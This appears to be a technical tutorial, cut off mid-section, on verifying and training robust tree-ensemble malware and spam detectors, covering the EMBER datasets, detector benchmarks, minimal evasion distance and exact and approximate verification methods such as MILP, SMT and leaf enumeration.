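# Verifying and training robust tree ensembles for malware and spam detection

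## Boosted trees in malware detection, and what a robustness certificate says

Malware detectors classify files as malicious or benign, and static detectors do this without running the file. In many static detectors, a program computes a fixed list of measurements, called features, chosen by people who know the file format. A machine-learning model then classifies the file from its feature values. Spam detectors often work the same way, using features of an account or a web link. Security engineers frequently use an ensemble of decision trees as the model. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists malware, phishing and online fraud among the uses. An attacker can respond by changing a few feature values until the verdict flips. The robustness problem for tree ensembles is to determine how large that change must be and whether anyone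 can prove that no smaller change works.

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the sample left or right, until the sample reaches a leaf, which holds a number. At each node, a greedy training algorithm tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that most improves the purity of the two resulting subsets (or most reduces the loss), and repeats the search within each subset. A tree ensemble adds or averages the leaf values of many trees into one score, and a score above zero means "malicious".

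The two common kinds of tree ensemble are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random sample of the training data, considers a random subset of the features at every split, and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error under a differentiable loss function while keeping all earlier trees fixed, and sums their outputs. This difference hardly matters for robustness once the trees are trained, because dividing a sum by the number of trees does not change its sign. LightGBM and XGBoost are two widely used gradient-boosting libraries. According to *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025), such libraries are at or near the state of the art on many tasks with tabular data, and they train quickly without a graphics card.

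### From an executable to a feature vector

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is the standard public dataset for malware detection. It provides features and labels for 1.1 million Windows Portable Executable (PE) files, the format of Windows programs and libraries, but not the files themselves, since copyright law often forbids sharing benign software. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files. The test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files, all from the last two months of 2017. Labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on each file. Files with no detections were labelled benign, and those with more than 40 were labelled malicious. Anderson and Roth describe the dataset as relatively easy for this reason.

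A PE file starts with headers, which give details such as the target machine, the compilation time and the address where execution starts. The sections after the headers contain the code, data and resources, and an import table lists the library functions the program needs. EMBER's extractor reads five groups of features from this structure and three more from the raw bytes.

| Feature group | What it records | Form in the vector |
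|---|---|---|
| General information | File size, size in memory, numbers of imports, exports and symbols, presence of a signature, resources, debug data and the like | Plain numbers and flags |
| Headers | Compilation timestamp, target machine, version numbers, code and header sizes | Numbers, plus 10 hash bins for each text field |
| Imports | Libraries, and functions within them | 256 bins for libraries, 1,024 for functions |
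| Exports | Names of exported functions | 128 bins |
| Sections | Name, size, entropy, size in memory, properties | 50 bins each for size, entropy and size in memory, plus bins for properties |
| Byte histogram | Share of each byte value in the file | 256 numbers |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Byte values paired with the entropy of the surrounding 2,048 bytes | 16 × 16 numbers |
| Strings | Number, length and character mix of printable strings; counts of paths, web addresses and registry keys | Summary numbers |

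Entropy here measures how unpredictable the bytes are, and compressed or encrypted data score high. The model needs a vector of fixed length, but there is no fixed list of possible function names, so a hash function assigns each name to one of a set number of bins. A given name always goes to the same bin, which it may share with unrelated functions. The complete vector has 2,351 entries, of which 1,280 describe imports.

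On these vectors Anderson and Roth trained LightGBM with its default settings, which give 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. With fewer than 1% of benign files flagged as malicious, the model detected more than 98.2% of the malicious test files. With fewer than 0.1% flagged, it detected about 93%. They also trained MalConv, a neural network with about a million parameters that reads raw bytes, on the files from which the vectors were extracted. MalConv detected 97.3% and 92.2% at the same two false-positive rates. It took ten days to train on two graphics cards, while the trees took three hours on a laptop, after 20 hours of feature extraction.

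### EMBER2024, and how trees rank against newer detectors

A second version of EMBER in 2018 added features for the data directories, the entries in a PE header that point to tables such as imports and resources. This lengthened the feature vector to 2,381 values (*Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, 2022). *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, including Anderson and Roth, 2025) is a larger revision, published seven years after the original. It contains 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, covering three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux executables and PDF documents. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 the test set. Five detections by unrelated antivirus products are now enough to label a file malicious, and the dataset excludes near-duplicates within each week.

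The vector grew to 2,568 entries. New groups cover the DOS header, the build-tool record that Microsoft's linker adds, the digital signature, and 88 warnings and errors that a parser can raise on a malformed file. The string group now covers 76 search patterns. Files outside the PE format use only the format-independent features, which are all in the first 696 entries.

The baseline also grew, to 500 boosting rounds with 64 leaves per tree, or as many as 32,000 leaves. It detects 94.48% of the malicious test files at a 1% false-positive rate. (The paper gives the area under its ROC curve, a threshold-free measure of ranking quality, as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another.) The detection rate is lower than the 98.2% of 2018, even though the model is bigger. The data probably explains this more than the model does, since the new test set has six file formats and a much looser criterion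 for malware.

Joyce and colleagues also added a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal initially detected. When the model was tested on these files mixed with the benign test files, its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. The drop is partly due to the rarity of malware in that mixture, but Joyce and colleagues interpret it as a real weakness against evasive files.

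Boosted trees and neural detectors are hard to compare across papers, because each paper uses its own files and thresholds. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 files from the 2017 EMBER collection and scored each on four measures. LightGBM on EMBER features was the only boosted-tree detector; the other 29 were neural networks that read bytes, with or without an added defence. The table shows results for LightGBM and the five undefended networks.

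| Detector | Overall | F1 at deployment | F1 on 2019–2022 files | Robustness to attack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, reads 100 KB | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MalConv, reads 2 MB | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| NGramConv, reads 500 KB | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| ResNet18, reads the file as an image | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
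| AvastStyleConv, reads 500 KB | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The trees lead on everything but speed, because feature extraction slows them down. But they beat BBDnn only narrowly, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that some of BBDnn's robustness comes from its short input window, since much of what an attacker adds to a file falls outside it.

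The figures for later years call for some caution because Ponte and colleagues lacked reliable first-seen dates and dated the files by the compilation timestamp in the header. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared compilation timestamps with first-submission dates in EMBER2024 and found substantial disagreement for both benign and malicious files. The benchmark also leaves out transformers and detectors that work on disassembled code.

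The clearest counter-example comes from disassembled code. *AsmRAG* (2026) presents a detector that compares a file's assembly functions with those of known samples. On files from June 2023 to December 2024, its F1 fell from 0.968 in the earliest quarter of the test set to 0.951 in the latest, while the F1 of a tree-based EMBER model fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The trees scored lower than the retrieval method at every point, and the gap widened as the files got newer. A network that classifies images of files scored lower than both throughout.

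Language models have a mixed record in malware detection. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) cites a study by Chawla and Prasad in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, judged decompiled programs with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for XGBoost. The paper's own system does better, detecting 93.47% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.45%. It asks a model with 8 billion parameters 32 yes-or-no questions about a file's behaviour. Gradient-boosted trees then classify the file using the 32 answers and a score derived from the model's internal representation of the file.

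On this evidence, boosted trees trained on hand-built features are still at least as good as networks that read raw bytes, but it is unclear how they compare with methods that analyse the code itself. Raff and Kapoor, both at the security company CrowdStrike, likewise write that features built on domain knowledge tend to perform best in malware detection.

### A three-tree ensemble, and the distance to an evasion

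A very small ensemble illustrates the robustness question. It has two features, the number of imports (x1) and the section entropy (x2), both normalised to run from 0 to 1.

| Tree | Test | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 at most 0.40 | +1.0 |
| 1 | x1 above 0.40 | −0.2 |
| 2 | x1 at most 0.25 | −0.7 |
| 2 | x1 above 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 3 | x2 above 0.70 | +0.3 |
| 3 | x2 above 0.50 and at most 0.70 | −0.2 |
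| 3 | x2 at most 0.50 | −0.6 |

A file with features (0.30, 0.80) collects +1.0, +0.5 and +0.3. Its score is 1.8, and the verdict is "malicious".

An evasion is a change to a malicious sample's features that makes the model call it benign. Suppose the attacker moves this file to (0.20, 0.45). The leaf values become +1.0, −0.7 and −0.6, the score is −0.3, and the evasion has succeeded. Its size depends on the yardstick. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, treat four:

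- L0 distance counts the features that changed: 2.
- L1 distance adds up the changes: 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45.
- L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: about 0.36.
- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature: 0.35.

Each norm is a crude model of what the attacker finds hard to change. L0 suits an attacker who can alter a few features at will but cannot touch the rest, and L-infinity suits one who can change every feature slightly. L-infinity is not very informative for yes-or-no features, such as whether a file has a signature, because any flip changes the value by exactly 1, so a limit below 1 rules out every flip.

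The minimal evasion distance, written r*, is the smallest change that flips the verdict on one sample:

r* = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ for which f(x + δ) ≤ 0,

where x is the malicious sample, f is the ensemble's score and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen distance. An attack is a search for some δ that works, and whatever it finds is an upper bound on r*. The move to (0.20, 0.45) shows that r* is at most 0.35 in L-infinity distance. It cannot show that r* equals 0.35, because a better search might find a shorter route.

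A robustness verifier proves that no evasion exists within some distance of a sample, which gives a lower bound on r* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*). That proven distance is the sample's certified radius. For the three trees, we can find a weak certificate without an algorithm. The nearest threshold to the sample is 0.25 on x1, a distance of 0.05. If each feature moves by less than 0.05, every tree returns the same leaf and the score stays at 1.8. In L-infinity distance, r* therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.35.

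The interval is wide because the argument covers inputs only up to the first leaf change, and one changed leaf does not flip this verdict. The score stays at or above 0.6 if only x1 changes, and at or above 0.9 if only x2 changes. An evasion must therefore change both features, so r* is exactly 2 in L0 distance.

An exact verifier computes r*, or always determines correctly whether an evasion exists within a given budget. These tasks are nearly equivalent, since a binary search over budgets turns yes-or-no results into a value for r*. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", in which case r* can be larger than the radius it has certified. Exact verification is slow in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Faster methods compute bounds on r* using the fact that the inputs reaching a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature.

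Researchers describe a whole detector by its verified accuracy, which is the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within a stated budget can flip the classification. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The EMBER2024 baseline misses about 5.5% of malicious files at its 1% false-positive setting, and an attacker with one of those files doesn't need to change it. Accuracy under a particular attack can overstate robustness, since a sample may survive only because the search was poor. The true share of robust samples lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

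All of these quantities depend on the detector's alarm threshold. The definitions still apply when the threshold isn't zero, because subtracting it from the score gives an equivalent detector with a threshold of zero. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also brings malicious samples closer to the benign side, so a certified radius means little without the false-positive rate at which it holds. For example, if the threshold is raised from 0 to 1.0, the example file still counts as malicious with its score of 1.8, but lowering x1 from 0.30 to 0.25 reduces the score to 0.6, which is enough to evade detection. Its r* in L-infinity distance falls to 0.05.

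### Feature changes and file edits

A certificate covers one sample, one fixed model and a set of changes to feature values. It does not apply to another file or a retrained model, and it does not directly cover the file edits that real attackers make. Kantchelian and colleagues state explicitly that they work in feature space and set feature extraction aside so that they can measure the weakness of the model itself.

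An edit that is easy for an attacker can still be a large change in feature space, as the compilation timestamp shows. An attacker can easily overwrite this header field, and Raff and Kapoor cite records of the practice in more than forty malware families. On a signed file, the edit also alters a second EMBER2024 feature, the gap between the timestamp and the date of the newest certificate. A shift of one day changes the timestamp by 86,400 seconds, so a radius of 0.05 over raw features would exclude even this edit. Changing a feature's units does not affect a tree's predictions, since its thresholds rescale with them, but it does affect every distance except L0, so the features need a common scale before one radius can apply to all of them.

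Adding content to a file can change more features at once. One of the attacks in EXE-Bench copies sections from benign programs into the malware, which still works afterwards. That one edit can alter EMBER's features for file size, section bins, both byte histograms and string counts. LightGBM's robustness score of 0.80 summarises how often the detector still caught malware after such attacks, with attack size measured in bytes inserted or replaced. Because the attacks were limited to 500 queries per file, the score is an upper bound on robustness. No formula converts it into a distance between feature vectors.

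The mismatch can also make r* too pessimistic, because its definition doesn't require that a working program with the features x + δ exists. The closest evasion of the three-tree ensemble might need a combination of import count and entropy that no functioning copy of the malware can have, and the attacker would then have to change the features by more than r*. A certified radius remains valid in that case, since it rules out evasion by any vector within it, realisable or not. To turn it into a guarantee about files, a defender would also have to show that every edit open to the attacker keeps the features inside the radius.

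## Exact verification by mixed-integer programming

The simple bounds show only that r* for the three-tree ensemble is between 0.05 and 0.35 in L-infinity distance. To find exact values, Kantchelian and colleagues express the search for the nearest evasion as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. The program grows only linearly with the size of the ensemble, and an off-the-shelf solver can work on it directly. Solving it can still take very long, and they prove in the same paper that no method can be fast on every ensemble unless P = NP.

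### Why evasion is NP-complete

The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of m clauses over true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "v1 or not v2 or v3", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Checking a proposed assignment is fast, but every known algorithm for finding one that works takes exponential time in the worst case.

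Kantchelian and colleagues turn such a list into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. The clause is false on exactly one path, and that path ends in a leaf with value −m. Every other leaf has value +1. With 13 clauses, the tree for "v1 or not v2 or v3" returns −13 when v1 is false, v2 is true and v3 is false, and +1 otherwise.

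If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, every tree returns +1 and the score is m. If it violates a clause, that clause's tree contributes −m, the other m − 1 trees contribute at most m − 1 in total, and the score is at most −1. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. Reversing the sign of every leaf gives the same result for negative scores, so a fast method for finding a benign-scoring input for any ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input only requires running it through the trees, which puts the problem in NP and completes the proof.

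This argument does not involve distance, so the problem is hard even for an attacker who can change the input by any amount. But the ensemble in the proof is artificial. For a working malware detector, any benign file that it classifies correctly already has a negative score, and the practical difficulty is finding the nearest input with a negative score. Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how hard that is for ensembles that ordinary training produces, and test it with a solver.

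### Building the program

A tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold the feature values fall. The program can therefore represent the changed file with one yes-or-no variable for the result of each distinct threshold test in the ensemble. The three trees contain four tests.

| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| p1 | x1 is at most 0.25 |
| p2 | x1 is at most 0.40 |
| q1 | x2 is at most 0.50 |
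| q2 | x2 is at most 0.70 |

Some combinations of answers are impossible, since a value that is at most 0.25 is also at most 0.40. The constraints p1 ≤ p2 and q1 ≤ q2 rule them out. A feature with K thresholds needs K − 1 such inequalities, one for each pair of consecutive thresholds.

A second set of variables records which leaf is active in each tree. Let a1 and a2 stand for the leaves of tree 1 (values +1.0 and −0.2), b1 and b2 for those of tree 2 (−0.7 and +0.5), and c1, c2 and c3 for those of tree 3 (+0.3, −0.2 and −0.6). Exactly one leaf per tree is active, so the variables of each tree sum to one:

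a1 + a2 = 1, b1 + b2 = 1, c1 + c2 + c3 = 1.

The leaves must also agree with the tests. At the root of a tree, the test holds exactly when the active leaf lies on the "true" side. For trees 1 and 2, which have only a root, this gives a1 = p2 and b1 = p1. Suppose that tree 3 first tests whether x2 is at most 0.70 and then, if so, whether it is at most 0.50. Its root gives

c2 + c3 = q2 = 1 − c1.

The lower node gets the weaker constraint c3 ≤ q1 ≤ 1 − c2. This is an inequality because the active leaf may lie elsewhere in the tree, in which case the lower node's test does not affect the output. Once the four test variables are whole numbers, these constraints force every leaf variable to 0 or 1. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables continuous, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

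One more constraint requires the verdict to flip:

1.0·a1 − 0.2·a2 − 0.7·b1 + 0.5·b2 + 0.3·c1 − 0.2·c2 − 0.6·c3 ≤ 0.

The objective measures the size of the change. If a feature stays between the same two thresholds, the smallest change is zero. If it moves to another interval, the smallest change takes it to the nearest edge of that interval. A feature with K thresholds therefore has only K + 1 possible smallest changes, and suitable weights on its test variables reproduce all of them. For x1, which starts at 0.30, the smallest change is 0.05 if it drops to 0.25, zero if it stays between the thresholds, and 0.10 if it rises past 0.40. The expression 0.10 + 0.05·p1 − 0.10·p2 gives these three values. For x2, which starts at 0.80, the expression is 0.20·q1 + 0.10·q2.

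| Distance | What the solver minimises |
|---|---|
| L0 | 1 + p1 − p2 + q2 |
| L1 | 0.10 + 0.05·p1 − 0.10·p2 + 0.20·q1 + 0.10·q2 |
| L2 (squared) | 0.01 + 0.0025·p1 − 0.01·p2 + 0.08·q1 + 0.01·q2 |
| L-infinity | b, where 0.10 + 0.05·p1 − 0.10·p2 ≤ b and 0.20·q1 + 0.10·q2 ≤ b |

Minimising the squared L2 distance finds the same point as minimising the distance itself. The L-infinity objective needs an additional continuous variable b, because the largest of several changes is not a weighted sum. Each feature can also have its own weight in the L0 objective.

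A file with x1 at exactly 0.40 still passes the test "at most 0.40", so 0.10 is only a lower limit on the upward move, which must be slightly larger. Kantchelian and colleagues handle such cases by adding a guard value of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance.

The same formulation produces large programs for real detectors. The EMBER2024 baseline would need up to 32,000 leaf variables and 31,500 yes-or-no variables, with fewer yes-or-no variables if several trees share the same test.

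### Constraints for dependent features

Additional linear constraints can exclude some of the feature vectors that no working file can have. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of K binary features of which exactly one equals 1. If p_i equals 1 when feature i is below 0.5, then the constraint is

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K = K − 1.

Suppose a detector has three flags for a program's target machine. A valid file sets exactly one of them, so exactly two of the three "below 0.5" tests must hold. Without this constraint, the solver could clear all three flags or set two at once, and report an r* that no real program could achieve.

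Implications work the same way. For example, a file without resources has a resource size of zero. If r equals 1 when the "has resources" flag is below 0.5, and s equals 1 when the resource size is below its smallest positive threshold, the constraint is r ≤ s.

Each such constraint removes inputs from the search, so r* can only stay the same or rise. If a constraint excludes a real file's vector, the program may certify a radius within which the attacker can still evade detection. The constraints must therefore hold for every file the attacker can produce.

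### Solving the three-tree ensemble

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Replacing the leaf variables with the test variables turns the flipped-verdict constraint into

0.6 + 1.2·(p2 − p1) − 0.5·q2 − 0.4·q1 ≤ 0.

The two q terms can subtract at most 0.9. If x1 stays between 0.25 and 0.40, then p2 − p1 = 1 and the score cannot fall below 0.9. An evasion must therefore move x1 out of that interval. The q terms must then cancel the remaining 0.6, which requires both to equal 1. So x2 must drop to 0.50 or lower, and x1 must either drop to 0.25 or lower or rise above 0.40.

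Lowering x1 takes a smaller change, and the nearest evasion is the point (0.25, 0.50), which scores −0.3. This gives r* = 0.30 in L-infinity distance, 0.35 in L1, about 0.304 in L2 and 2 features in L0. An attacker can reach these distances exactly, because both tests accept a value equal to the threshold. With strict tests ("below 0.25", "below 0.50"), which Kantchelian and colleagues use, an attacker could approach the L-infinity, L1 and L2 values but not reach them.

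A solver finds r* by branch and bound. It first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. The result is a lower bound on r*, since removing a requirement cannot raise the minimum. For L1 distance this first bound is 0.20, at a solution with q1 = 0.25, but q1 represents a yes-or-no test and must be 0 or 1. The solver therefore treats q1 = 0 and q1 = 1 as separate cases. The first has no solution. The second has a bound of 0.3375, with p1 = 0.75, so the solver splits again on p1. Setting p1 = 1 gives a solution that meets the whole-number requirement, at a distance of 0.35. Setting p1 = 0 gives a bound of 0.375, which is higher than 0.35, so the search ends with r* = 0.35.

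### Infeasible programs and timeouts

A defender who only needs to know whether the ensemble withstands a given budget can add the budget as a constraint. With the constraint b ≤ 0.29 in the L-infinity version, q1 and q2 cannot both equal 1, since that would require b to be at least 0.30. The q terms can then subtract at most 0.5 from a score of at least 0.6, so the program has no solution.

This proves robustness because every changed file within the budget corresponds to a setting of the variables, and any such file that evaded detection would have a setting that satisfies all the constraints. No setting does, so 0.29 is a certified radius for the sample.

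A solver that runs out of time before finding r* usually still provides an upper and a lower bound on it. The upper bound is the distance to the best evasion found so far, and the lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the unfinished cases. Suppose the solver in the L1 example stops after its first split, and the best evasion known is the attacker's earlier move to (0.20, 0.45), at distance 0.45. Then r* lies between 0.3375 and 0.45, and 0.3375 is a valid certified radius.

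Published results do not always include both numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues applied their program to a boosted ensemble that they had trained to resist evasion, and the solver was still expanding its search after a day on a six-core machine. They started it from an evasion found by a fast attack and reported the best solution after an hour. Those values are upper bounds on r*, so the hardened model may be less robust than reported.

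### Trees against other models on two digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare trees with other classifiers. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images of 28 × 28 pixels, each pixel scaled to between 0 and 1. They chose digits over security data because the labels are reliable and each feature is one pixel, which can vary independently of the others. For 100 test images that every model classified correctly, they searched for the nearest evasion under each of the four distances. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the exact optimum for five of the seven models.

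| Model | Test error | Evasion search |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Boosted trees, 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers, each taking its maximum | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Linear model, L1 regularisation | 1.5% | Exact |
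| Linear model, L2 regularisation | 1.5% | Exact |

The two tree ensembles had among the lowest error rates but were the least robust models under every distance measure. Tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough to evade them. The linear models were harder to evade, although their error rate was about six times as high.

The best-effort searches give only upper bounds on r*, so the neural network and the support vector machine, which came out as the hardest model to evade, may both be less robust than they appear. The ranking of the trees doesn't depend on these bounds, because the solver also found the exact r* of the paired linear classifiers, which had the same error rate as the random forest and were clearly more robust. The error rates are slightly optimistic, since Kantchelian and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. The difference between error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% is one test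 image.

It is less clear how far the ranking extends beyond digits. In EXE-Bench, LightGBM scored higher for robustness than all five undefended neural networks, but its attacks edit files, often by adding bytes that the networks read directly. A model that is fragile in feature space can still resist attacks if the attacker cannot easily make the required changes.

### SMT solvers and enumeration

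Other exact verifiers replace the MILP with a logical formula. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of solvers for formulas that mix true-or-false logic with arithmetic. Their tool, VeriGB, describes each leaf by the tests on its path and the value it returns. A tree is then an "or" over its leaves, and the ensemble is an "and" over its trees, plus an equation that adds up their outputs. VeriGB adds the condition that no feature moves by more than the budget and that the class changes. If the solver finds values that satisfy the whole formula, they are an evasion. If it shows that none exist, the sample is robust at that budget. (Einziger and colleagues present this as the first formal verification of gradient-boosted models, but the 2016 program had already given exact results for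 boosted trees.)

VeriGB keeps the formulas manageable by removing every leaf that the sample cannot reach within the budget and by running a separate query for each wrong class in parallel. A malware detector benefits only from the first optimisation, since it has just one wrong class.

Einziger and colleagues tested the tool on all ten MNIST digits, using 200 training images and a limit of ten minutes per image. The table shows results for changes of at most one grey level out of 256 per pixel.

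| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Evasion found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

At depth 10, doubling the number of trees cut the share of images proved robust from 53% to 15%. The larger model is not necessarily less robust, because the share of images with a known evasion also fell. Its true robust share could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. Timeouts also explain why, in the full results for 50 trees of depth 8, VeriGB proved 42.5% of the images robust to changes of five grey levels but only 40% robust to changes of three, although robustness to five implies robustness to three.

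Timeouts varied a lot between datasets. On photographs of traffic signs, which have more features and 43 classes, only 1% of the queries timed out, even for large models. Depth also affected robustness itself. Among MNIST models with about 96% accuracy, VeriGB proved 53% of images robust for 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. The deeper model had no timeouts, so they don't explain its lower percentage.

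*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that lists every combination of leaves that some input can reach, without using a general-purpose solver. VoTE goes through the trees in order, narrows the set of possible inputs at each test, and abandons a combination as soon as that set is empty. The three-tree ensemble has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of leaves. Three are impossible because they require x1 to be both at most 0.25 and above 0.40. The remaining nine each correspond to a region of inputs with a single score.

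| | x1 at most 0.25 | x1 above 0.25 and at most 0.40 | x1 above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 above 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| x2 above 0.50 and at most 0.70 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| x2 at most 0.50 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The two negative regions are the ones the MILP found. Enumeration relies on discarding many combinations, which is only possible if the trees keep testing the same features. In a collision-detection task with six features, VoTE checked 3,000 test samples against changes of up to 0.05 per feature. It took 69 seconds for 25 boosted trees of depth 10, and 42 minutes for a random forest of 25 trees with depth up to 20. On digit images with 784 features, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could list all the regions for at most four trees, and stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. To get any robustness results for images, they had to limit changes to a 5 × 5 pixel window. EMBER vectors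 have more than 2,000 features, so full enumeration is unlikely to work for a malware detector trained on them.

They also retrained the collision models with noisy copies of the data. The share of robust samples rose in most cases, but verification became slower. For the largest random forest, the robust share rose from 29.6% to 32.7%, while verification time rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. They attribute the slowdown to longer branches, which create more combinations. This result and the MILP solver's failure on the hardened digit model suggest that exact verification can be slowest for the models a defender most wants to verify.

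VoTE also accounts for rounding error. A detector rounds as it adds up its leaf values, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the score. VoTE therefore uses the same 32-bit numbers and order of operations as the libraries that trained the models. A verifier that is exact only for real-number arithmetic could in principle certify a sample whose computed score falls on the other side of the threshold.

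### Questions about all inputs

Since 2025, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and their collaborators have used solvers to check every possible input at once. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get different verdicts. They can also require a minimum confidence for both verdicts, to exclude pairs close to the decision boundary. The three-tree ensemble is sensitive to the number of imports alone, because with x2 at 0.50, lowering x1 from 0.30 to 0.25 changes the score from 0.9 to −0.3.

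A per-sample certificate covers limited changes to any of the features of a known file, whereas sensitivity verification covers unlimited changes to a few features of any file. If a detector is not sensitive to the compilation timestamp, for instance, no attacker can evade it by editing only the timestamp, whatever the file. A finding that the detector is sensitive is harder to use, because the pair of inputs that shows it may look nothing like a real program, and the finding does not give r* for any particular piece of malware. The guarantee also cannot usefully be extended to all features together, since any detector that ever gives both verdicts would fail.

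The search is also harder, as the solver has to find two inputs instead of one. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that deciding whether an ensemble is sensitive to a single feature is NP-hard, even if every tree has only one test. Finding a benign-scoring input is easy for such ensembles, because each feature can take its lowest-scoring value independently of the others. The proof uses the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target k. For each number, one tree adds either that number or zero to the score, and a last tree adds −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Changing the last tree's feature flips the verdict only if the chosen numbers sum to exactly k.

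Ahmad and colleagues used a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles linear constraints on yes-or-no variables. Varshney and colleagues found that a plain version of the 2016 MILP was slower than the pseudo-Boolean solver, but their optimised version was about ten times faster than earlier methods and handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. The optimised version also steers the search towards inputs that resemble the training data, which makes the pairs it finds more informative.

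Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a different defect, the glitch, which is a narrow range of one feature in which the output jumps and then jumps back. The three-tree ensemble has a glitch at x2 = 0.50, where its output changes from benign to malicious as x1 rises past 0.25 and back to benign as x1 rises past 0.40. Finding glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth 4, and the MILP needs three copies of the variables in the 2016 formulation, one for each input. Chandra and colleagues ran the same searches with Gurobi and with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. On two web-spam models, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per feature, Gurobi settled the question for 174 of 175 features and found glitches in 166, while Z3 settled none. This compares the two kinds of solver directly, though not on the per-sample problem.

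A single pair of inputs can show that a model is sensitive, but not how much of the input space is affected. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of affected regions to within 10%, with at least 90% probability. They tested their tool on 3,194 problems, including some from web-spam data. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, it finished 1,552, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counter. The ensembles had at most 100 trees and a maximum depth of 6, making them far smaller than the EMBER2024 baseline.

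## Faster bounds from leaf boxes

Exact verification of a single sample can take an hour or more when the ensemble has a few hundred trees. A defender who wants certificates for thousands of files can often use a lower bound on r* instead, if it is close to r* and quick to compute. Chen and colleagues derive such bounds in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* from the geometry of the trees, without a general-purpose solver. They start with the leaf box, the set of inputs that reach a given leaf.

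### Leaf boxes and the single tree

The tests on the path to a leaf confine each feature to an interval. A feature that the path never tests has an unlimited interval.

One pass through the tree gives all the boxes. The root's box is the whole input space. If a node tests whether a feature is at most η, and the node's box has the interval (l, r] for that feature, the left child gets the interval (l, min(r, η)] and the right child gets (max(l, η), r]. The other intervals stay the same.

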